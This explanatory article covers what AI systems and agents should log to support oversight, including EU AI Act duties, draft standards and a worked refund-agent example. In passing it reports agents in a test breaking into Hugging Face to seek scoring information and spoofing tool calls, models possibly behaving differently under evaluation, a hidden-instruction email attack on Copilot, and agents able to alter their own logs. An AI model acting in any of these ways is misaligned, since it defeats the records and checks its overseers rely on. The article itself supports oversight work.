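# Data collection pipelines for governing AI systems: what must be logged to support oversight

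## Why overseeing an AI system depends on its records

Organisations use a data collection pipeline for AI governance to record what an AI system received and did, keep those records, and pass them to the people who oversee the system. Those people include the engineers who built it, the businesses that use it, regulators, incident investigators and members of the public affected by its output. Nearly all software keeps logs, mostly so that engineers can trace faults. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also need logs because an engineer with the complete program and the user's exact question still cannot work out which answer the user got. The program determines only the probability of each possible answer, and the system selects one at random according to those probabilities.

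### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software generates a random number and uses it to pick a token according to these probabilities, so it picks "all" in about 44 of every 100 runs. It then adds the token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes new probabilities. After "all", "the" has a probability of 0.77 and "of" only 0.02. The process repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

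The system prompt and the temperature setting also shape the result. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the software places before the user's words without showing them to the user. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens. Temperature controls how likely the system is to pick a token other than the most probable one.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. In the notation of *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), for a prompt $z$ and an output $x$ that consists of tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$:

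$$p(x \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid z, x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. With the textbook's numbers, "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and "all of" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.02, or just under 0.009. The probability of a response several hundred tokens long is the product of several hundred such factors, so any one wording is usually very improbable. Overseers care instead about the combined probability of every output that shares some feature, such as every answer that contains a dangerous drug dose.

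That combined probability can be small enough that testing misses it and still matter a great deal in use. Suppose that a customer-service system discloses another customer's address in one conversation out of a thousand, and that conversations are independent. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends 20 to 50 tasks as a good start for a test suite. A team that runs 50 tasks once each has a probability of 0.999⁵⁰, about 95%, of never seeing a disclosure. If the team runs every task ten times, the probability is still 61%. But if the system handles 10,000 conversations a day in use, it will disclose an address ten times a day on average.

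This arithmetic is kind to the tests, since it assumes that test conversations trigger the fault as often as real ones do. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give reasons to doubt that. Testers mostly work in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use, and some models can detect that they are under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently there. (How well past records can pin down the rate of a rare event is a statistical problem of its own.)

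Rerunning the conversation is a poor substitute for a record. A developer who hears of the leaked address and repeats the customer's exact words will get a harmless answer 999 times out of 1,000, and the answer may vary between runs even with random sampling turned off. Without a log of the original answer, the developer has only the customer's account of it.

### Agents, tool calls and transcripts

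An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing. The action is usually a tool call, a request by the model that other software carries out, such as a search, a payment or a command. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, an agent still works by predicting tokens, with actions added to what the model can generate. So the choice between paying an invoice and querying it can also depend on a random draw.

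The textbook reproduces a short run of an early agent design called ReAct. The model has to name a device, other than the Apple Remote, that controls the program Apple originally designed the remote for. It writes a line of reasoning and requests a search for "Apple Remote". The result mentions a media program called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no page with that title and returns a list of similar titles, one of them about motor racing. The model picks "Front Row (software)" from the list, reads that page and gives the keyboard function keys as its answer.

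The reasoning in that run is the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers or acts. Each step can produce an event record, a structured entry that records what happened, when, which system did it and under whose authority. The ordered event records of one run, from the first instruction to the last action, form a transcript. Someone who saw only the final answer would not know that one search had failed, or that the outcome had depended on a choice from a list.

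The risk of harm grows with the number of actions an agent takes. If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm, an agent that takes 200 actions has an 18% chance of doing harm at least once. An early mistake also becomes part of the input to every later action. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents, accordingly treats an agent incident as the whole trajectory that leads to the harmful state.

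A transcript is good evidence of what passed through the model but weaker evidence of what happened in the world. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run by telling the customer that it has booked a flight. Someone has to check the airline's database to find out whether the reservation exists. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) value the chain of thought as a source of clues about false assumptions and undesirable plans, but warn that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

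### Logging, monitoring and auditing

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines logging as recording system events and activities for monitoring, auditing and forensic purposes. Monitoring is watching the system as it acts, early enough for a person or a program to step in. Rao and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a system after its release. Auditing is judging what the system did against a standard, such as a law, a contract or the company's own stated policy.

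If a company logs everything but monitors nothing, evidence of a leak goes unnoticed until somebody checks the logs. Monitoring without logging may still prevent harm, for example when a filter blocks suspect messages and then discards them, but an auditor can't check what the filter blocked or let through.

Auditing requires the most complete records, because a standard usually covers every case of some kind. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a firm whose agent summarises a folder of documents and emails them. To support a claim about those emails, the firm needs evidence that every email within the claim's scope conforms to it. Suppose the firm claims that a person approved every message to an outside address. If the agent sent 1,000 such messages and the log holds only 900, all with approvals, the firm has not supported its claim, because it has no evidence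 for the other 100.

### Who needs the records

Lawyers call the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The provider mainly wants to know whether the system's behaviour is changing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which came to suspect that several changes had combined badly, although each had looked beneficial alone. To detect such a shift, a provider needs comparable records from before and after the update, and enough of them to tell a real change from ordinary variation between runs. According to Anthropic, when users report that an agent feels worse, engineers without a fixed set of tests can only guess and check.

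A deployer may need to decide whether to stop an action before the agent takes it, and that decision often depends on the agent's earlier steps. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, considers an agent that reads confidential material and later in the same session tries to send something outside the company. Company rules may allow the agent to send it in isolation but forbid sending it after the agent has read that material. Whoever or whatever decides therefore needs the record of the session so far before the message goes out. A perfect transcript an hour later would be too late for this decision, though it may be what an investigator wants.

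Regulators ask whether an organisation met its duty, and a log may provide only part of the answer. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties. A company could keep flawless logs of a system that nobody supervised. To show supervision, the records must also include who saw the proposed action, what they decided, and when.

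An incident investigator needs to find out what happened and why, and the why is much harder to establish from outside. For example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email that contained hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues observe that public advisories described the flaw but left out the information needed to determine how and why the assistant complied. Investigators would need the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning, the outputs and the history of changes to the defences.

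Investigators had much of this kind of material when they studied a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be looking more for information on how the test scored them than for the answer keys. Network traffic alone would probably not have supported that conclusion. The data still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. METR also wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according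 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but transcripts from the incident cannot settle that.

A job applicant turned down by an AI system may also need its records to find out why. Part of the answer lies in the CV as the software read it, the criteria for the job, the model's assessment, and any human decision that followed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for such systems. Its items include whether the timestamps, model version and stage of processing in the log are enough to reconstruct each event, and whether the log covers outside AI components that contributed to the output. Chance may also have affected the result. If the same system would have passed the same CV in 40 runs out of 100, an honest explanation would include that fact, but the record of a single run does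 not contain it. The applicant usually holds none of these records and depends on the deployer or provider to have kept them.

### The stages of the pipeline

Records go through six stages between an action and a conclusion about it, and a later stage can seldom restore what an earlier one lost. In the first stage, capture, the harness and the tools write event records as the system works. The main design choice here, which the recruitment checklist raises, is whether to log only metadata or the full content. Metadata might show that the software processed the applicant's CV at 14:02 and rejected it, but not why. Full content would help more, but it requires more storage and processing and reduces privacy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes these drawbacks as still in need of study.

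Version identification ties each record to the exact model, system prompt, harness and tools in use at the time. Investigators need this to group incidents that involve the same system and to reconstruct individual incidents. A busy system also produces far more text than people can read, so someone has to decide which records to store in full and which to examine, and has to be able to find the relevant ones later. In the Hugging Face case, there was so much text that METR had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

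Protection means keeping the records from being lost or altered, including by the agent they describe. Most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. Retention and access rules determine how long the records are kept and who may read them. Oversight can conflict with privacy here, because the transcript that would explain a refusal or a leak may also contain a stranger's private conversation.

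The last stage is inference, where someone uses the records to explain a past action or estimate how the system will act in future. The results are only as reliable as the earlier stages. If one in ten of the customer-service system's conversations was never logged, a search of the log that finds no leaked addresses can rule out leaks in at most nine-tenths of the conversations.

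## What laws and standards require to be recorded

Lawmakers have mostly left companies to decide what their AI systems should log. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general logging duty, but it specifies exact fields for only one kind of system, and the technical standards meant to supply the detail are still drafts. California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, but do not require them to keep the logs they would use to detect those incidents.

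### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, border control and policing. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. Software that rejects job applicants would therefore normally count as high-risk. A customer-service system normally would not, even if it leaks addresses, so Article 12 does not require a log of its conversations.

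Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's page *Article 12*, requires providers to build high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control, usually for at least six months.

Article 12 also requires the logging to capture events relevant to three purposes. The first is identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The second purpose is the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and the third is the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

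For most high-risk systems, the article gives no further detail. It does not specify whether a recruitment system's log must contain the CV, the model's assessment, the system prompt or the model version. If a provider logged only metadata and an inspector objected that nobody could detect discrimination from it, both would have to rely on the article's requirement for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

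The exception is remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. For these systems, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Suppose police point such a system at a station entrance for a day, and it reports 12 matches with a watchlist among the 40,000 people who walk past. The minimum log would hold the hours of use, the watchlist, the 12 matching images and the names of the officers who checked them. An auditor could work out how many of the 12 matches were wrong, but not how many people on the watchlist had walked past unrecognised, because the log would leave out every image that produced no match. Storing all 40,000 faces would help answer that question but would intrude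 much more on privacy. The minimum log also omits the model version and the similarity score required for a match, so if matches jumped from 12 to 30 the next day, the auditor could not tell whether the cause was a change in the crowd or a software update.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Other articles of the Act create duties that a company would struggle to meet without logs. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. The deployer must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

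Under Article 72, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to judge whether it still complies with the Act. Much of that data may have to come from deployers. If a hospital runs a system on its own computers, the provider may hold no logs and will see only what the hospital passes on. The article also exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces, so the provider of a face-recognition system they use may see little of its logs, even though these are the logs whose contents the Act specifies most closely.

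Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is generally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A causal link is hard to establish that quickly without a record of what the system did. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction protects some of the evidence, but Article 73 does not list the records an investigation needs. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, reports that an international standard on the data that incident reports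 should contain was still in development in July 2026.

### When the duties start

The EU postponed most of this in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I. Its stated reasons include the late arrival of standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

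The same dates apply to the duties in Articles 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 belong to a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, they probably bind no one before December 2027, because the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

If a company puts a recruitment tool on the market before the December 2027 date, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Companies often replace the language model inside a product, so if that counts as a significant change in design, most such products will come under Article 12 fairly soon. Otherwise, a tool could run for years without the logs that the Act requires of a newer competitor.

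The Parliament and Council moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and told the Commission to write rules under the machinery regulation that reflect the Act's requirements, including those on logs, monitoring and incidents.

### The two draft standards

Providers can choose how to comply with Article 12, but following a harmonised standard is safer. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

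Two draft standards cover logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, while the European draft, prEN 18229-1, adapts it to the EU AI Act. The European standards bodies add an annex that maps a standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption of conformity depends on that annex.

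The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main basis for choosing what to log and requires an organisation to consider it when deciding which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which to record. Triggers for logging include software errors, unusual inputs, user requests, suspected attacks, model drift and human intervention. A log entry can contain a timestamp, the identity of the component or user that produced it, an event-type code, the content itself and a severity rating. Logs can also cover communication between the system and its components and the system's use of external data, a scope broad enough to include an agent's tool calls.

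Because the draft leaves so much to the organisation, its documentation rules may matter more than its lists. The technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log. It must also cover the accuracy of timestamps, any limits due to privacy or storage, and what happens if the log's memory fills up. If a model's inputs were not logged, an auditor can at least read why the provider left them out.

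VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the draft's clause on what each log must contain. Most of the required items concern errors: codes, messages, severity, the failed operation, any retries or fallback, and recovery steps. The clause also covers timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. These requirements suit software that fails visibly, but a language model that recommends a dangerous drug dose produces no error code, so a log built around errors could show nothing unusual.

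CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* defines what traceability means under Article 12. Logs must let someone reconstruct how the system was functioning in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a narrower aim than explaining an output. A recruitment system could pass both checks even if its log didn't show a rejected applicant the reason for the decision.

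The European draft is more demanding in other respects. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, such as an approval that never arrives. Providers must decide how much traceability a system needs by examining the hazardous situations it could create, including whether the harm would be irreversible. The draft groups the events to log by the purposes in Article 12 and requires providers to keep reassessing which events they log. ISO/IEC's reason for such reassessment is that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". CEN has put human oversight in a separate draft.

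Neither logging standard is final. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures, including a small drafting group for the six most delayed drafts, to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Smith reports that by June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment. Publication of prEN 18229-1 is planned for 30 May 2027, only six months before Article 12 begins to apply. The logging draft also relies on an unfinished European risk-management standard. European Parliament Research lists only one harmonised standard under the Act so far, on quality management.

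### How Spain's supervisor reads Article 12

In the meantime, providers can use a non-binding guide from the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), which turns Article 12 into a procedure. The provider starts from its inventory of risks and the measures it has taken against them. For each measure, the provider decides whether it needs a record as evidence that an event took place, and notes that decision in its risk documentation. It then does a similar exercise for post-market monitoring and for human oversight, where the guide links the logs to the deployer's duty to spot serious incidents, inform the provider and interrupt the system.

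AESIA also lists 19 items that records often contain. The list goes well beyond Article 12 and includes the model's version and configuration, the input data and its source, the outputs, the time of each action and any attempt at unauthorised access. For face recognition, the guide adds the system's confidence in each identification, the camera, the location and any software updates. These additions would fill some of the gaps in the legal minimum.

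The worked examples are less complete than the list. For an AI system that delivers insulin, the guide suggests recording the time, type and amount of each dose, the patient's glucose level before and after, alerts, and interactions with other medicines. If a patient collapsed, an investigator could check whether the dose had suited the glucose reading. But the example omits the model version, so the investigator might not learn that the system had been updated the night before. The example of a system for promoting employees also omits the model version. Neither these examples nor the one on face recognition involves an agent.

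### China, California, New York and the EU's code of practice

Few texts other than Article 12 require a company to log what its AI system does. The table separates texts that call for such logs from texts that only create duties that are hard to meet without them.

| Text | Legal force | Logs of the system's operation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Binding from December 2027 | Requires the capability; fixes fields only for remote biometric identification |
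| EU AI Act, Articles 26(5), 72 and 73 | Binding, with the limits on timing described above | Presuppose them |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Suggests them as one method of monitoring |
| China, TC260 framework | Guidance | Calls for them, covering system and user activity |
| California, SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Presupposes them |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Presupposes them |

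TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety and Governance Framework advises operators of large-model services to keep logs of system and user activity. It makes no exception for low-risk uses, so it would cover an ordinary chatbot that falls outside Article 12. The framework is not a law, but China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs. China's computer emergency response centre has also recommended a complete log-auditing mechanism for users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

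The EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act says pose "systemic risk". The Act requires providers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents. The code commits its signatories to monitor their models after release but lets them choose the method. Options include privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, user feedback, and rewards for finding faults. European Parliament Research says that following the code brings no presumption of conformity with the Act, although the Commission treats the code as a practical tool for compliance.

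Under California's SB 53, a developer that has trained a model with a very large amount of computing power (a "frontier developer") has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

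In California, one kind of critical safety incident that developers must report is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. To recognise such an incident, the developer would need at least a transcript of what the model did, and probably its chain of thought. Because the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers the incident, a developer that kept neither record might never discover anything it had to report.

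### Is there a common baseline?

Several of these texts mention logs, but their wording only partly supports the conclusion that regulators and standards bodies already agree that logs must be automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an autonomous system's chain of decisions.

The laws and standards are most consistent on automatic logging. Article 12 of the EU AI Act and CEN both require systems to be capable of it. ISO/IEC allows manual logs as well as automatic ones. California and New York do not require any operational logs.

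Article 12 contains nothing about tampering, so a provider could comply with its wording by writing events to an ordinary file that an administrator, or the agent itself, could edit. Two standards go further, though following either will be voluntary. ISO/IEC requires organisations to identify what is needed to protect a log's integrity, and lists checks for tampering among the processes that logging can include. CEN has a clause on protecting logs.

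The gap is even wider on completeness. Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to a system's purpose, which under the European draft means enough information to verify conformity. Neither requires a provider to record every step between an instruction and an action, which would be necessary to reconstruct an agent's decisions. AESIA's guide comes nearer to the supposed baseline, with its long list of items and its principles of integrity and authenticity, but it has no legal force. The baseline is therefore closer to what guidance documents recommend than to what any of these laws requires.

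### Systems outside these duties

Article 12 does not cover most everyday uses of language models, including general chatbots, coding agents and office assistants, unless a company uses them for a high-risk purpose. The Act also excludes systems that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Models that a laboratory uses only internally are a harder case. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. The artificialintelligenceact.eu edition of *Article 12* defines "putting into service" to include a provider's own use of a system in the Union for its intended purpose. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system therefore cannot avoid the logging duty by never selling it. But an AI laboratory that has an unreleased model write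 code or run experiments is not using it for any purpose listed in Annex III, and the Act broadly exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market.

The agents in the Hugging Face break-in were taking part in a test, so even if Article 12 had already applied, it would not have required OpenAI to keep their transcripts.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law does not specify what evidence the assessments must use, so a developer could submit its summaries on time without having logged what its internal agents did.

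## What to record at each step of a model's work

Most laws leave companies to decide what their logs contain, so engineers must choose which fields to record for each event. The choice is easier with a particular failure in mind, because engineers can then work out which fields would answer an investigator's questions about it.

### A refund that broke the shop's rules

On 4 March, a customer asks a shop's AI agent for a refund on a £180 coffee machine that arrived 46 days earlier. The shop accepts returns for only 30 days, so the agent should refuse. It searches the shop's help pages and gets two passages. One gives the 30-day rule. The other allows 60 days and comes from a page about Christmas orders, but the search software has cut off the heading that limits the offer to purchases in November and December. The agent proposes a refund. An automatic check finds that the amount matches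 the order, a member of staff approves the refund, and the payment company sends the money.

The table gathers the fields that the event records of this run would ideally contain. They come from several steps.

| Field | Content in the refund case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run, step and parent identifiers | Run 81; step 6, the refund request; parent step 5, the approval | Which events belong together, and what led to each? |
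| Time | 10:06:41 UTC, 4 March | When did each event happen? |
| People, agent and authority | Customer 2207; the service agent, which may refund up to £200 but needs approval above £150 | Who asked, who acted, and what could they do? |
| Full input to the model | System prompt, customer's message, order details, memory, both passages, tool definitions | What information did the model have? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no fixed seed | How much could the output vary? |
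| Output and token probabilities | A request to refund £180, with the probability of each token | What did the model choose, and how likely was it? |
| Chain of thought | "Delivered 46 days ago. Returns allowed for 60 days." | What reasons did the model give? |
| Tool call and result | Refund £180 on order 5512; "accepted", reference RF-930 | What did the harness request, and what came back? |
| Safeguard verdict | Amount check: pass | Which checks ran, and with what result? |
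| Human approval | Approved by a staff member after four seconds; the screen showed "£180, within policy" | Who agreed, and on what information? |
| Effect in the world | £180 reached the customer's card on 6 March | What actually changed? |

Each record should also point to a configuration manifest, which lists the version of every component that could have affected the output.

### Removing the fields one at a time

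Without run identifiers, a shop that serves hundreds of customers at once cannot reliably tell which searches and refunds belong together. Timestamps would not solve this, since two runs can search the help pages in the same second. The parent identifier records which earlier event led to each event. This matters when an agent does several things in parallel, because a search that came before a refund may have had nothing to do with it.

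An investigator who starts from an outcome also needs a way to find the relevant log entries. The shop's accountant, who notices the refund first, has the payment reference RF-930 but doesn't know about run 81. *Agentic process evidence* calls a transcript "only a pile of logs" if it never names the outcome it affected. Its proposed format for session logs has an optional field for the things a session produced or handled.

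Without timestamps, reviewers can't tell that the approval took four seconds, or whether someone corrected the help page before or after the agent read it. Clocks on different machines can differ, so parent identifiers are more reliable than timestamps for ordering events that happened close together.

Without the authority field, a mistaken refund looks the same as an unauthorised one. Here the agent had permission to refund £180 with approval, so tightening its permissions would not address the fault. Authorisation software often loses this information because, according to Tallam, existing systems reduce a chain of delegation to one of its members, usually the most recent caller. Suppose the service agent, which has a limit of £200, passes requests to a payments agent that may refund up to £1,000. If the record names only the payments agent, a refund of £600 looks legitimate. Tallam's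 design gives a chain only the permissions that all its members share, which would cap the refund at £200. Software can apply that rule only if it has the whole chain.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates two structures that an auditor needs. The delegation graph records who gave authority to whom, from the user through the deployer and its agents to the tool. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it went. In the refund case, every delegation was valid, and the mistake appears only in the provenance graph, where a passage about Christmas orders leads to a refund on a January purchase. If an attacker had planted a false refund rule in the help pages, that fault would also appear only in the provenance graph.

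The investigator therefore needs the exact text that the model received. Suppose the log contains only the identifier of the Christmas page. The investigator opens the page, sees the heading about November and December, and concludes that the model ignored it, when in fact the search software had cut it off. The shop then rewrites the system prompt or changes models, and the software keeps cutting headings off passages. If someone edits the page the next day, the investigator can't even rely on it to show what the original passage said.

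Other parts of the input could explain the refund. The system prompt may include an instruction to settle complaints quickly. The agent's memory, which holds notes from earlier conversations, may contain a promise staff made to this customer. The tool definitions, which describe each tool to the model, may present the refund tool as suitable for any return. An investigator has to read these parts of the input to rule them out.

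It is hard to judge how far the refund depended on chance without the sampling settings and token probabilities. But the probabilities can mislead anyone who looks only at the final step. Suppose that when the model's chain of thought states how many days the shop allows, "30" has a probability of 0.7 and "60" has a probability of 0.3. The model then requests the refund with a probability of 0.99 after "60" and 0.02 after "30". The overall probability of a refund is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.31. If the model wrote "60", a log that covered only the refund request would show 0.99, as if the refund had been almost certain. Probabilities for the chain of thought would reveal the earlier choice, but not every provider supplies them.

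Without the chain of thought, an investigator would know that the model received both passages but not which one it used. The model might have granted the refund because the customer described a broken machine and a ruined birthday. The line about 60 days in the chain of thought makes the Christmas passage the more likely cause, although a chain of thought does not always match the reasoning behind an action.

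A record of a tool call without its arguments would show that the agent requested a refund but not whether it was for £180 or £1,800. Without the result, investigators couldn't tell what information the agent had when it replied to the customer. Some calls in a transcript may also never have taken place. *Agentic process evidence* reports that the independent review of the Hugging Face break-in found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

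If the log omits safeguard verdicts, a reviewer can't tell whether the amount check passed the refund, raised an alarm that staff dismissed, or never ran. The verdict should also name the rule, since "pass" here meant only that £180 matched the order, and nobody had written a check on the delivery date.

It also matters when the software records the verdict. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, requires each record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. A record written before the refund shows that the decision to allow it came first, whereas one written afterwards cannot prove that anything was checked before the refund was made. The format requires a record before every payment by a system that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, and expects another after it. A shop's refund agent would not normally be classed as high-risk, so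 the shop could choose to write only the later record.

To judge whether an approval is good evidence of oversight, an investigator needs to know what the staff member saw. Here the screen showed the amount and the words "within policy", which the agent had supplied. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, also want records of actions that an agent should have referred to a person but did not. The approval screen cannot provide these records because nobody opened it, so separate software has to compare each refund with the £150 rule.

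Finally, "accepted" meant only that the payment company had put the refund in a queue. Without the company's record, the shop does not know whether the money has left or whether it can still cancel the refund. If the connection had dropped after the company received the request but before its answer arrived, the agent's transcript would show a failed refund, and a second attempt might pay the customer twice.

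### Where to capture the records

No single piece of software can supply all these fields. The shop could have the agent log its own actions, or it could collect records in the harness, at a network gateway that carries the agent's traffic, or from the systems that receive its requests.

| Capture point | What it captures in the refund case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The agent's own account of its search, reasons and refund | Whatever the agent leaves out or misreports |
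| Harness | The input it assembled, the model's output, the tool call and its result | Anything the model provider adds or withholds on its own servers; what the payment company did later |
| Network gateway | Messages to and from the model provider and the payment company | Searches that run inside the shop's own software; traffic that it cannot decrypt or that takes another route |
| Receiving system | The refund request and the payment | The conversation, the passages and the reasoning; possibly which agent made the request |

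Logs that an agent writes itself are useful for finding faults but are weak evidence in a dispute. Sharif's format has five levels of trust and allows agents to write their own records only at the two lowest. At the top three, a separate component, such as a gateway, should write the records and sign them with its own key.

The harness offers the most detail. *Agentic process evidence* describes hooks, points in the harness where other software can receive each prompt, tool call and reply as it occurs. But the harness is within the agent's reach, so a coding agent that can edit files on its own machine may also be able to edit the harness's settings.

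A gateway works even if the harness emits no events. It can also capture activity that the harness logs as one line. If an agent runs a script it wrote, the harness may record a single command while the script sends 500 requests. The gateway would record all 500 if they passed through it, but not why the agent ran the script.

Kühlewind and Birkholz put particular weight on the receiving system, which records each request as it arrived rather than as the agent reported it. If the harness log shows a refund of £18 and the payment company's log shows £180, the payment company's figure is better evidence of what the customer got. This approach depends on the receiving company's cooperation, and Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

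Using two capture points also lets the shop compare the two logs and find discrepancies it would miss with only one. If the payment company lists 41 refunds for the day and the harness lists 40, one refund took place outside the harness or its record is missing.

### Joining records across agents and organisations

An agent's work often involves more than one company, each with its own log and numbering. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user whose agent asks a booking agency's agent for a cheap flight. The agency's agent asks an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Without linked records, the user cannot show which of the three agents made the mistake or know whom to ask for a refund.

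Their solution is to send a small set of identifiers with every request. A trace identifier stays the same for the whole job, and a parent identifier names the event immediately before. The request also identifies the acting agent and the person it is acting for.

Suppose the coffee shop hands its refunds to a payments agent at another firm. The shop's harness creates trace T1 when the customer first writes. It sends the refund request with T1, the approval as the parent event, and a note that the service agent is acting for customer 2207. The payments firm copies T1 into its records, gives its event a new identifier, and passes both on to the bank. An auditor can ask all three organisations for their records of T1 and follow the parent identifiers back to the customer's message. If the payments firm drops the identifiers, the auditor has to match the bank's record to the shop's by amount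 and time.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record. Interaction records hold what people and agents wrote to each other, including approvals and refusals. Action records hold calls to other systems. Delegation records show who passed which permissions to whom, with any limits. Authorization transition records show how permissions changed during a run. In their sample, a user's approval changes calendar permission from read-only to read and write. In the refund case, the staff member's approval at 10:06:40 would add permission to refund order 5512. If the agent had sent the request at 10:06:39, the records would show that it acted before it had permission.

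### What OpenTelemetry records by default

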